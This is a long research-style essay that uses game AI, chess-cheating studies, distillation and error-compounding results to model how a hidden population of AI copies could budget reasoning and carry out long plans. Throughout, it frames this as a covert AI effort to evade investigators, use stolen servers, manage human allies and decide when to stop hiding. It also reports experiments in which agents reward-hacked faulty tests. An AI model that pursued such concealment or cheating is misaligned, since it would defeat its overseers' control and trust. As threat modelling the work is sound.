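Suppose the program plans 1,000 simulations. After 600, it has tried the leading move 350 times and the runner-up 150 times, a gap of 200. The runner-up could still overtake if it received all 400 remaining simulations, so a completely safe rule would continue the search. STOP counts only a fraction of them toward the runner-up, and the best setting for Go was 40%. That adds 160, which is less than the gap, so the search ends. To use the time saved, the program plans each search to last 2.5 times its even share.

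Baier and Winands tested their Go program on a 13×13 board against GNU Go, an older program that works differently. Their program had 30 seconds per game.

| How the program used its time | Games won |
|---|---|
| Even share of the remaining time | 25.5% |
| Fixed time per move | 27.6% |
| STOP's average timing, as a fixed schedule | 32.8% |
| Best method from earlier research | 35.3% |
| STOP | 39.1% |

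With a fixed time per move, the program needed 49 seconds per game to play as well as it did with STOP in 30 seconds, or 63% more time. STOP also helped in slower games, winning about 60% of them against the best earlier method on a full-size board with 15 minutes per game.

Reducing the time from 49 seconds to 30 is useful, but it is much less than the 99-fold saving in the earlier example, where 1% of steps were critical. Most moves in Go probably benefit from some search, which would make the critical fraction much larger than 1%. STOP also has to begin a search before it can judge whether to end it, so every move takes a non-negligible amount of computation.

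Just over half of STOP's improvement over dividing time evenly came from using more time early in the game. The rest came from responding to the individual position. Baier and Winands separated the two effects by giving another version of the program STOP's average time for each stage, regardless of how its search was going. That version won 32.8% of its games.

Baier and Winands also tried to measure how critical each decision was. The program can estimate how much a point on the Go board matters from how often the side that owns it wins the simulated games. One version made this estimate in the first tenth of a second of each search, adjusted the remaining time to match, and won 27.3% of its games. Another version used the average importance for that stage of the game, taken from 1,000 earlier games, and won 31.7%. The average helped more here than a quick estimate from the actual position,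 and Baier and Winands suggest that a tenth of a second may have been too short for a reliable estimate.

The benefit of dividing thinking time well varied between games. The next table shows how often programs won against an opponent that split its time evenly across moves. A 50% win rate would mean no benefit. Breakthrough is a race to the far side of the board, and Catch the Lion is a small version of Japanese chess.

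| Game | STOP | STOP's average timing, as a fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 65.0% | 55.1% |
| Catch the Lion | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Breakthrough | 58.2% | 47.2% |
| Othello | 54.8% | 50.4% |

STOP's results correspond to an advantage of about 110 Elo points in Connect-4 but only about 35 in Othello. A fixed schedule helped in Connect-4 but not in the other three games, where all of STOP's benefit came from responding to the search.

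Another rule extended the search when the two leading moves were close. It raised the win rate to 58.7% in Connect-4 but left it at 50.0% in Othello. Baier and Winands suggest that in Othello the two moves may often be equally good, or that a little more search can't show which is better. In either case, the choice looks difficult but isn't a critical decision.

### When quick moves are good enough

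Baier and Winands also tested whether a program could save time by playing quickly near the end of a game. They gave two versions of a program one second per move, but one version switched to a tenth of a second ten turns before the average game ends.

| Game | Games won by the version that sped up |
|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 49.1% |
| Othello | 49.0% |
| Go (13×13) | 38.4% |
| Breakthrough | 36.6% |
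| Catch the Lion | 31.4% |

Cutting the thinking time for late moves in Connect-4 and Othello by 90% made no measurable difference over 1,000 games, so those moves were mostly routine. Players often settle these games well before the end, after which thinking harder helps neither side much. In Breakthrough and Catch the Lion, both sides can set traps until the end, and a leader who moves too quickly can lose the advantage. The last part of an AI population's plan might likewise be routine only if its opponents could no longer do much to stop it.

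### How people spend their thinking time

Human chess players also tend to think longer when thinking is more useful. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish chose when it looked one step ahead with the move it chose when it looked about 15 steps ahead. They defined the benefit of computation as the difference in winning chances between the two moves, as judged by the deeper search. In one example, the benefit was high because the shallow search took a pawn with the queen, and the deeper search found that this would allow checkmate.

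Under all 11 time limits, players spent longer on positions where the benefit was higher. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4, or 40 percentage points of winning chance, than when it was zero. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) found that players averaged about ten seconds per move in other ten-minute games on the same site. So even on decisions that could change the result, players seem to have spent less than twice the usual time on average.

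The players couldn't know how much thinking would help until they had done it. Their thinking times followed an estimate of the expected benefit more closely than the actual benefit. This estimate took into account how much deeper search might change the value of each move. Players thought longer when several moves might turn out to be best, as a planner guided by the value of computation would, even if deeper search then confirmed their first choice.

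Russek and colleagues found that, under every time limit, stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to its benefit, but they describe the difference as modest. Within individual games, the correlation between time and benefit was mostly between about 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. This may mean that even good players struggle to recognise critical decisions. The measure is also imperfect, because people don't search as Stockfish does and often prepare their opening moves.

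Howard tested whether players spend the right amount of time on each move. If they do, an extra second on a move should raise their chance of winning by as much as having one second less for later moves lowers it. He estimated the loss from having a second less by comparing results from similar positions with different amounts of time left. He estimated the gain from an extra second by comparing moves the same player made at the same turn, in similarly good positions, in games with different time limits.

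In one-minute games, an extra second on a move improved a player's winning chances by at most 1.1 percentage points but reduced them by 1.7 points later. Howard estimates that players in the games with the largest errors thought for about 40% too long. The problem was worst among weaker players and when little time remained. He found no significant error among the strongest players at any time limit. But his test compares averages, so a player could pass it even if they thought too long about some moves and too briefly about others.

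In one-minute games, Lichess beeps to remind players when they have ten seconds left. Players then moved faster and made larger mistakes, but probably improved their chances of winning, because the extra time helped them more than better moves would have. Howard couldn't rule out that some players sped up too much.

Howard also found that extra time improved moves, even though moves made after longer thought were often worse. He used the difference between three- and five-minute games to isolate the effect of time, and found that each extra second improved a move by about 0.03 pawns (the unit engines use to measure an advantage). Within three-minute games, each extra second of thought went with a move that was about 0.04 pawns worse, because players spend longest on the hardest positions, where they also make the largest mistakes. Records of an AI agent's decisions could similarly make extended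 reasoning look harmful when the decisions were simply harder.

### What one or two strong moves are worth

Timing experiments measure how well players divide their own thinking. Another approach gives a weak player a few moves from a much stronger one. Keren (2026) used this approach in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* to study cheating in chess. Two versions of Stockfish rated 1500, a rating typical of a player past the beginner stage, played each other. A version rated 3190, stronger than the human world champion, could choose a limited number of White's moves.

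Keren averaged each result over a million games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The last column, which is not from Keren, gives the approximate Elo advantage for each score s, calculated as 400 × log₁₀(s ÷ (1 − s)).

| Help given to White | Average score | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 10 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 | 10 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 | 60 |
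| One well-timed move | 0.705 | 150 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 | 265 |

Getting help on one well-timed move was much more useful than getting it on five randomly chosen moves. Help on a single randomly chosen move made no useful difference, presumably because most of the weak engine's own moves were good enough or came when the result was hard to change. The small advantage without help comes from moving first.

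To decide when to step in, the helper estimated how White's final score would change if the strong engine made the next move and the weak engines played the rest. It compared this gain with the best gain it could expect by waiting, as estimated by a program trained on 100,000 recorded games. The helper stepped in if the immediate gain was at least as large, after a small adjustment that Keren tuned by experiment.

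Under a simpler rule, the helper stepped in whenever the immediate gain in expected score passed a threshold, without considering the future. This rule scored 0.656 with one move, 0.762 with two, 0.838 with three and 0.907 with four. The best thresholds rose as the helper used up its moves. With three moves available, the threshold was 0.133 for the first and 0.193 for the last. An AI population with a limited amount of extended reasoning would have a similar reason to become more selective as it ran out.

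Even the better rule didn't always choose the best moment. Keren played each game twice, once from the moment the helper chose and once from the next moment that met its condition, and kept the better result. This raised the score for one move from 0.705 to 0.743. Some of the increase probably came from having two attempts, since the weak engines choose their moves partly at random.

These results look more impressive measured by score than by Elo rating. Two well-timed moves, or 5% of White's moves in a 40-move game, took White about 63% of the way from its unaided score to winning every game. In Elo, those two moves gave White an advantage of about 265 points, which is 16% of the 1,690-point difference between the two engines. One move gave about 9%. The Elo percentages are rough because ratings based on different groups of opponents are difficult to compare, according to Stockfish's documentation.

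Both scales are useful because the value of the help depends on the opponent. Against an equally weak opponent, two strong moves were often enough to win. With the same 265-point gain, White would still be 1,425 points below an opponent rated 3190 and could expect to score about 0.0003 per game. Keren didn't test such games, and the Elo formula may be inaccurate over such a large gap. But occasional excellent decisions would probably be a poor substitute for consistent strength against an opponent who played every move well.

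The value of a strong move also depends partly on how well the player handles the routine moves that follow. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the 1500-rated engine went on to average 0.81, while people with similar ratings averaged 0.64. With the same expected score at move 15, the engine averaged 0.67 and people averaged 0.58. Keren therefore subtracts about 0.08 when applying the results to people, and estimates that one well-timed move would give a human player a score of about 0.63.

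### The cost of choosing the moment

Keren's helper made few moves but evaluated every position. With the simple threshold rule, it compared ten possible moves at the weak engine's level with ten at the strong engine's level on each turn. The better rule also used the strong engine's evaluations. The helper therefore probably did at least as much computation as playing the whole game itself would have taken.

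The experiment measured the value of rare good moves, not a saving in compute, because it did not count the computation needed to find them. Keren limited the number of strong moves because cheaters want to avoid detection systems, which often look for many excellent moves that are hard to find.

Picking out the moves that deserve extended reasoning might not be cheap for an AI population. If extended reasoning costs $100 per decision, using it at all 40 moves of a game costs $4,000. Using it at only two costs $200, plus the cost of picking out those two. On Keren's figures, using it at one randomly chosen move would gain nothing. A cheap but imperfect way of choosing might score anywhere between the 0.512 for a random move and the 0.705 for a well-timed one. Keren didn't test a cheap method, and the Go program's attempt to judge importance in a tenth of a second shows that a quick estimate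 can be poor.

Some of the work can be done in advance. Finding the best thresholds for three moves took Keren over a month on a 32-core server when every trial used real games. With a simulator built from recorded positions, the search for four thresholds took about eight hours. In a test with three thresholds, those found with the simulator scored almost the same as those found by the slower method (0.835 against 0.838). The simulator made the rule faster to design, but the helper still had to evaluate every position to apply it.

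Keren also found that a fixed allowance for each game leaves some of the helper's moves unused. When the helper could make up to three moves, it made all three in only 44% of games. In the rest, it often made fewer because White was already winning. He suggests setting an average allowance over many games instead, so that the helper can make fewer moves in easy games and more in hard ones. A population of AI copies could share a compute budget in the same way, giving more to the copies that faced critical decisions.

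## Reusing one expensive conclusion across many copies

Copies of a model can share conclusions as well as a compute budget. If 10,000 copies face the same critical decision, one of them can reason about it at length and pass on its conclusion. It can write a plan or notes for the others to read, or save the answer where they can look it up when the question recurs. Whoever controls the model can also train it to give the conclusion without the long reasoning, a method called distillation.

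### The cost of each use

If a conclusion costs s to reach and copies use it m times, each use costs s/m + r, where r is the cost of retrieving the conclusion and checking that it fits. With s at $100, m at 10,000 and r at 10 cents, each use costs 11 cents. More uses would barely lower this, because 10 of the 11 cents pay for retrieving and checking.

The total saving depends on h, the share of critical decisions that a stored conclusion fits. The population pays for extended reasoning only at the other critical decisions, which include the first time each question comes up. The average step costs f + q·(r + (1 − h)·s), where f is the cost of a quick response. The table uses the earlier figures of one cent for f and 1% for q.

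| Critical decisions that a stored conclusion fits (h) | Average cost of a step | Times cheaper than without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.51 | 2 |
| 90% | $0.11 | 9 |
| 99% | $0.02 | 48 |

Reuse therefore helps most when many copies do similar work, such as renting servers from the same few companies. The decision to stop hiding comes up only once, so the copies have no earlier answer to look up, though one copy could reason about it for all the others.

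Written plans also give each copy more to read. At GPT-6.2 Astra's discounted price for rereading, a 5,000-token plan adds 0.2 cents to the cost of every step. A collection of 1,000 such plans would add $2 per step, so copies would have to search the collection and load only the plans they needed.

Tests on agents suggest that stored reasoning helps when the task stays the same. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its reasoning between moves, and the cheap model in *The Tasteful Agent* benefited from advice drawn from earlier runs on the same repairs.

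### Gwern's reply to Kidd

With distillation, a copy doesn't have to look up the conclusion, because it has been trained to give it quickly. Gwern Branwen made this point against Kidd's claim that expensive reasoning would keep the number of copies small. He argued that the main use of a reasoning model is to produce training data. When the model solves a problem, its developer can remove the dead ends from the reasoning and train the next model on what is left. The next model needs less search for such problems and can use its search for harder ones.

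On this view, a developer whose model costs 1,000 times too much to deploy should keep training. Successive, better models might soon cost 100 times too much, then ten times, and eventually less than the target. Gwern also thought developers would need to keep training, because the gains from extra search on a fixed model come quickly at first and then level off.

Ord's essay for Forethought describes the same cycle, in which search improves a model's ability and distillation puts the result into a new model. A simple version, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to sample many lines of reasoning and train on those that reach the correct answer.

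One commenter asked what would provide the feedback in areas other than games and mathematics. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can check a formal proof, but a summary of a book is much harder to grade. Ord suggests that a developer could generate many essays, have the model edit them, and keep the best. An AI population trying to predict which human allies would inform on it would have few past cases to learn from.

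Distillation also requires access to the weights and enough chips to retrain the model. Copies working for businesses through a developer's service would normally have neither. Copies on stolen servers would have the weights but perhaps not the chips.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Gwern's main example was a series of Go programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The last of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with an untrained neural network and learned Go by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

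Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how this worked. For each position, the network gives a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the result. A tree search uses these to explore how the game might continue, and produces better move probabilities, π. Training then brings p closer to π, and v closer to the actual result, z. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, it minimises

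(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which gives it better moves to imitate.

After training the program for 40 days, Silver and colleagues rated it with its search and rated its network alone. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
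| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had searched with 176 graphics chips two years earlier. By the Elo formula, the network would win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan. This supports Gwern's argument, since training let the network respond quickly with roughly the strength of an earlier search program.

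But search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula may be unreliable over such a large gap. Distillation can therefore let a model reach a fixed level of skill with little computation, but that may not be enough against an opponent who runs an equally good model with search.

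Training also took a lot of search. An earlier three-day run used 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move, which is roughly a billion searches if games lasted about 200 moves. Even if the trained network fully replaced search, it would have to make about a billion moves before it saved as many searches as training used. At 1,000 steps a day each, 100,000 copies would take that many steps in ten days, but a single copy would need almost 3,000 years.

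### How much search extra training replaces

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens to try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method and tested versions of them with different amounts of search per move.

On a nine-by-nine board, a player given ten times as much training compute reached the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search. A player that needed to examine 450 positions per move would need 30 after ten times as much training, and two after 100 times as much.

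The extra training saves compute overall only if the player uses it often enough. If the original training took T compute and search takes c per move, ten times as much training takes an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of c on each move. The savings match the extra training compute after about 9.6 × T/c moves. If T equals the compute needed to search for a million moves, that is 9.6 million moves.

Jones was surprised that training and search could be exchanged so easily, because he had expected search to need much less compute. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. This suggests that training suits common decisions and search suits rare ones. But Jones's exchange rate may not apply elsewhere, because Hex at this size is simple enough for programs to play perfectly, so a well-trained network can reach a point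 where search can't improve its play.

### Distilling the reasoning of language models

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tried to train a language model to choose immediately between listed options as it would after reasoning. For each training question, Qwen3.8-27B wrote two separate lines of reasoning and gave each option a probability after each one. The researchers averaged the two sets of probabilities and trained the same model to give those averages without reasoning first. They used no correct answers and no stronger model.

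On nearly 11,000 test questions, Qwen scored 73.8% without reasoning and 79.5% with it. The distilled version scored 79.2% and answered a typical question in about a tenth of a second.

Results varied widely around the average. The distilled model kept most of the benefit of reasoning when it had to recognise what a user wanted or whether a request was harmful. It kept a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two hard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Duan and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer the weighing of options but not calculations that need intermediate results. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a fast program to agree with the slow one on every input.

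Distillation might handle many critical decisions if they resemble weighing evidence about a person. It would probably fail on decisions that resemble a long calculation, unless the same calculation came up again and its stored answer could be reused.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests Gwern's prediction more broadly. Without written reasoning, models' time horizons doubled about once a year. With reasoning, they doubled every 182 days on software tasks, according to an earlier estimate. So quick responses were improving, but most of the progress since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning. At those rates, the ratio of the horizon with reasoning to the horizon without it would double about once a year. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different tasks.

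The falling price of a given ability fits Gwern's argument better, since it probably comes partly from distillation into small models. His argument seems right about abilities that models already have, but so far the newest abilities have still needed long reasoning.

### Libratus and the limits of a stored strategy

The poker program Libratus combined stored conclusions with fresh reasoning. In January 2017, it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to prepare for individually.

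According to Brown and Sandholm (2017), Libratus computed a general strategy, or blueprint, before the match for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same. It usually followed the blueprint in the first two rounds of betting. From the third round on, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the situation it was actually in. Each night, it also computed responses to some of the professionals' most common opening-round bets that the blueprint didn't cover.

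Used alone, Libratus's stored strategy (the blueprint) roughly matched the best earlier poker program. It lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, with a margin of error of 15. When Libratus also did fresh calculations in the later rounds, it won by 63 thousandths per hand, with a margin of error of 28.

### When a stored answer no longer fits

A store of answers is less useful when situations don't recur. *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (Orton, 2021) tested this with Stockfish. One player had 10 milliseconds per move but could use stored moves from 50-millisecond searches. The stored moves helped a great deal against a predictable opponent. They helped less as the opponent varied its moves, and the best size for the store grew. If an opponent chooses between two moves at each turn, there are 1,024 possible sequences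 after 10 turns and over a million after 20.

When the opponent varied its moves too much, it lost more from playing worse moves than it gained from being unpredictable. Most suppliers and landlords doing ordinary business with an AI population would have no reason to be unpredictable, but investigators might look for situations that the stored plans didn't cover.

Copies must also recognise when a stored answer applies. The poker program Libratus could safely treat a bet of $101 as $100, but a bet of $150 might need a different response from a bet of either $100 or $200. In Brown and Sandholm's tests on a smaller version of poker, calculating a new response to an unfamiliar bet made the program less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet to a familiar size.

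A few false matches can cancel the benefit of reuse. If one match in 1,000 is false and each false match costs $100,000, the average loss is $100 per match, which equals the cost of the extended reasoning that each match avoids.

An answer can also go out of date even when the situation looks exactly the same. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives an example in which the first player secretly sees a coin toss and can either sell the coin or bet on it. Selling earns 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. If the first player bets, the second player guesses how the coin landed, winning $1 if right and losing $1 if wrong. The second player does best by guessing heads 25% of the time, which holds the first player's average winnings to zero.

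If the sale values of heads and tails are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time. A second player who kept to the old answer would lose an average of 50 cents a game against a first player who noticed. The guess looks the same in both versions because only the sale values have changed. To avoid this, copies would have to record the facts behind each conclusion and keep checking them, which raises r. Outdated conclusions in the weights are harder to replace because someone has to retrain the model.

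### Errors that reach every copy

Copies that share a conclusion also share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 copies face a decision with a 1% chance of error. If they reason independently, about ten will get it wrong. If they all use one conclusion, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all will.

Sharing one conclusion is much less risky for the plan if a single mistake would expose the whole population, because at least one of many copies reasoning independently will almost certainly make a mistake. Sharing is riskier if the plan can survive losing some copies but not all of them. It also makes careful checking affordable, since a $10,000 check on a conclusion used 10,000 times adds only $1 per use. But if copies of the same model do the checking, they may repeat the original mistake.

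Bad methods can spread through shared records too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

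Correcting the record helped only partly. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents both a working method and apparent permission to use it. An AI population that stored a bad method might likewise need to delete it rather than just mark it as wrong.

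Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If copies were trying to behave well until they were ready to act, cheating that spread like this could draw attention to many of them at once.

The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such habits would start or spread in other work.

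How agents passed on their experience also mattered. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Short notes may be a safer way to share conclusions than full records, though they could leave out details that another copy needs.

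## How reliable long plans are when most steps are done quickly

Each copy can learn what to do from stored plans and conclusions, but the copies still have to carry out thousands of steps, mostly with quick responses. Per-step reliability, p, is the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. A p that looks excellent on a short test can be too low for a long plan.

### How errors compound

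If every step has to succeed, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this equal to a target success rate S and taking logarithms gives n · ln p = ln S, so the longest plan that meets the target has

n = ln S / ln p

steps.

| Per-step reliability (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
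| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

If steps fail independently at the same rate, making errors ten times rarer allows a plan about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but it increases the length of plan that has a 50% chance of success from 69 steps to 693.

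A long plan can fail on its routine steps even if every critical decision is right. Suppose that in the earlier plan, with 10,000 steps of which 50 are critical decisions, extended reasoning gets each critical decision right 99% of the time and quick responses get each routine step right 99.99% of the time. The chance of getting all 50 critical decisions right is then 61%, and the chance of getting all 9,950 routine steps right is 37%, so the plan succeeds 22% of the time. Perfect critical decisions would raise this only to 37%. This calculation also leaves out any critical decisions that the planner fails to notice.

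The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p is the same at every step, and that one error ruins the plan. All three assumptions can be false for real plans, sometimes to the planner's advantage.

If errors cluster in certain plans, long plans succeed more often than the formula predicts. Suppose a population carries out half its plans flawlessly and gets 98% of steps right in the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average, so the formula gives a 1,000-step plan one chance in 23,000 of succeeding, but such plans actually succeed about half the time.

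### How a model's own mistakes lower its accuracy

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays the same over a long task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "chair" for −30, the right answers to "apple" followed by "chair" were 12 and then −18. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the task tested execution separately from planning.

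The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. Five of them got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If it had a constant 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of having made no mistakes would have stayed above 50% through turn 68.

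Accuracy fell partly because the models had more text to read at each turn. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the mistakes in that text also mattered by rewriting the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

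Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in a turn without reasoning, but GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy when it reasoned, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

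This counts against reserving reasoning for critical decisions, because an AI population that did so would do most of its work in the mode where earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. But removing earlier answers from the record reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason, and it takes less compute than reasoning at every step. It also leaves less text to reread. Telling the models to check their own answers worked less well.

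The population could also afford a little reasoning at every step. In the earlier example, where q is 1% and extended reasoning costs $100, increasing the cost of a quick step from 1 cent to 10 cents raises the average cost per step only from $1.01 to $1.10. If only one step in 10,000 were critical, the same change would raise the average from 2 cents to 11 cents.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than running a business or deceiving an investigator, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one based on online shopping. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and they note that further training might change the results.

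### Voting on each step

Several copies can also attempt the same step and act on the majority answer. With three independent tries, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies err. At a p of 99%, the chance of a correct majority is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.9997

Voting over three tries extends the 50% length from 69 steps to about 2,300, at three times the cost. Five tries extend it to about 70,000 steps, at five times the cost. Voting adds little to the total cost when critical decisions account for most of it. In the example above, tripling the one-cent cost of a quick response raises the average cost of a step from $1.01 to $1.03.

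Voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. If one step in 1,000 misleads all the copies in the same way, and the rest of the 1% error rate is independent, three tries at each step raise the length at which a plan has a 50% chance of success to only about 560 steps. No number of tries can raise it past 693.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe MAKER, a system that used voting to solve a very long Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a small model that doesn't reason. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually succeeded with five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, and almost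 always failed with more.

MAKER used a new call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Because no prompt included the long record of earlier answers, self-conditioning had little chance to build up.

For each move, MAKER collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

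1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

About one in 1,000 short answers from GPT-4.1 mini was wrong, so a million moves without voting would have contained about 1,000 errors. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, the formula gives about one error in a billion moves. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer plan needs only slightly more computation per step.

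MAKER completed the puzzle without error. Most moves needed only about three votes, though one took 18 rounds. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, so on this task a long answer was a warning sign of error. Reasoning models had error rates similar to those of small models without reasoning, and using them would have cost thousands of dollars more.

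The experiment supports the idea that an expensive planner can supply a strategy and leave its execution to cheap copies. But several features of the puzzle made this easy:

- Meyerson and colleagues put a working strategy in every prompt, so no copy had to invent one.
- A short description of the disks told each copy everything it needed to know.
- Each step had one correct move under that strategy, so a program could count matching votes.
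- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one, and the copies rarely repeated each other's mistakes. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times.

Renting a server through a web form has some of these features. Writing to a nervous supplier has few of them, because many letters would work, none of the copies knows what the supplier is thinking, and all of them may misjudge the supplier in the same way. If the copies instead argued until they agreed, the mathematics behind MAKER would no longer apply. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves debate out of its analysis of error correction because debate messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

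The size of each step also matters, because separate answers rarely match in full when each call has to produce m moves. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the compute needed grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1). With p at 99%, the whole task would take about 23,000 times as much compute at 1,000 moves per call as at one. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting when each model did many additions in one answer.

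### Errors that can and can't be repaired

Many errors don't end a plan. If a copy sets up a server wrongly, it can notice the fault and start again. If the copies repair a share r of their errors in time, the rate of fatal errors is (1 − p)(1 − r). When p is 99%, repairing 90% of errors extends the 50% length from 69 steps to 693, as much as raising p to 99.9% would. If each repair takes ten extra steps, the plan becomes only about 10% longer.

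This kind of recovery helps explain why METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time, have grown. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

Irreversible errors limit how much recovery can help. A copy can't unsend a message that reveals the plan, or persuade a human ally to stay quiet after the ally has gone to the police. If p is 99% and one error in 20 is irreversible, the 50% length can't exceed about 1,400 steps, however well the copies repair the other errors.

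A planner could concentrate its checks on steps where an error would be irreversible. Suppose a 10,000-step plan has 200 such steps, and the copies can repair errors on all the others. If p is 99%, all 200 go right only 13% of the time. With three independent votes on each, they all go right 94% of the time, and the plan needs only 4% more quick responses. Voting before an irreversible step takes much less compute than extended reasoning, but it doesn't help if all the copies misjudge the situation.

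The planner also has to know which steps are irreversible, and some of them look routine, as critical decisions can. People trying to expose the plan can provoke errors that a population would rarely make on its own.

### How long agents last before failing

METR's time horizons show more realistically how success declines with task length, because the tasks require planning and let agents correct their mistakes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. The 50% time horizon, h, is then a half-life, so the agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), and its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

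The longest time horizons have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 27-hour figure is for new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR found that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Later researchers fitted a more flexible curve, 2^(−(t/h)^κ), in which a κ below 1 means the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Estimates of κ for leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The table applies Ord's constant rate (κ = 1) and the lowest estimate (κ = 0.6) to a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

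| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |

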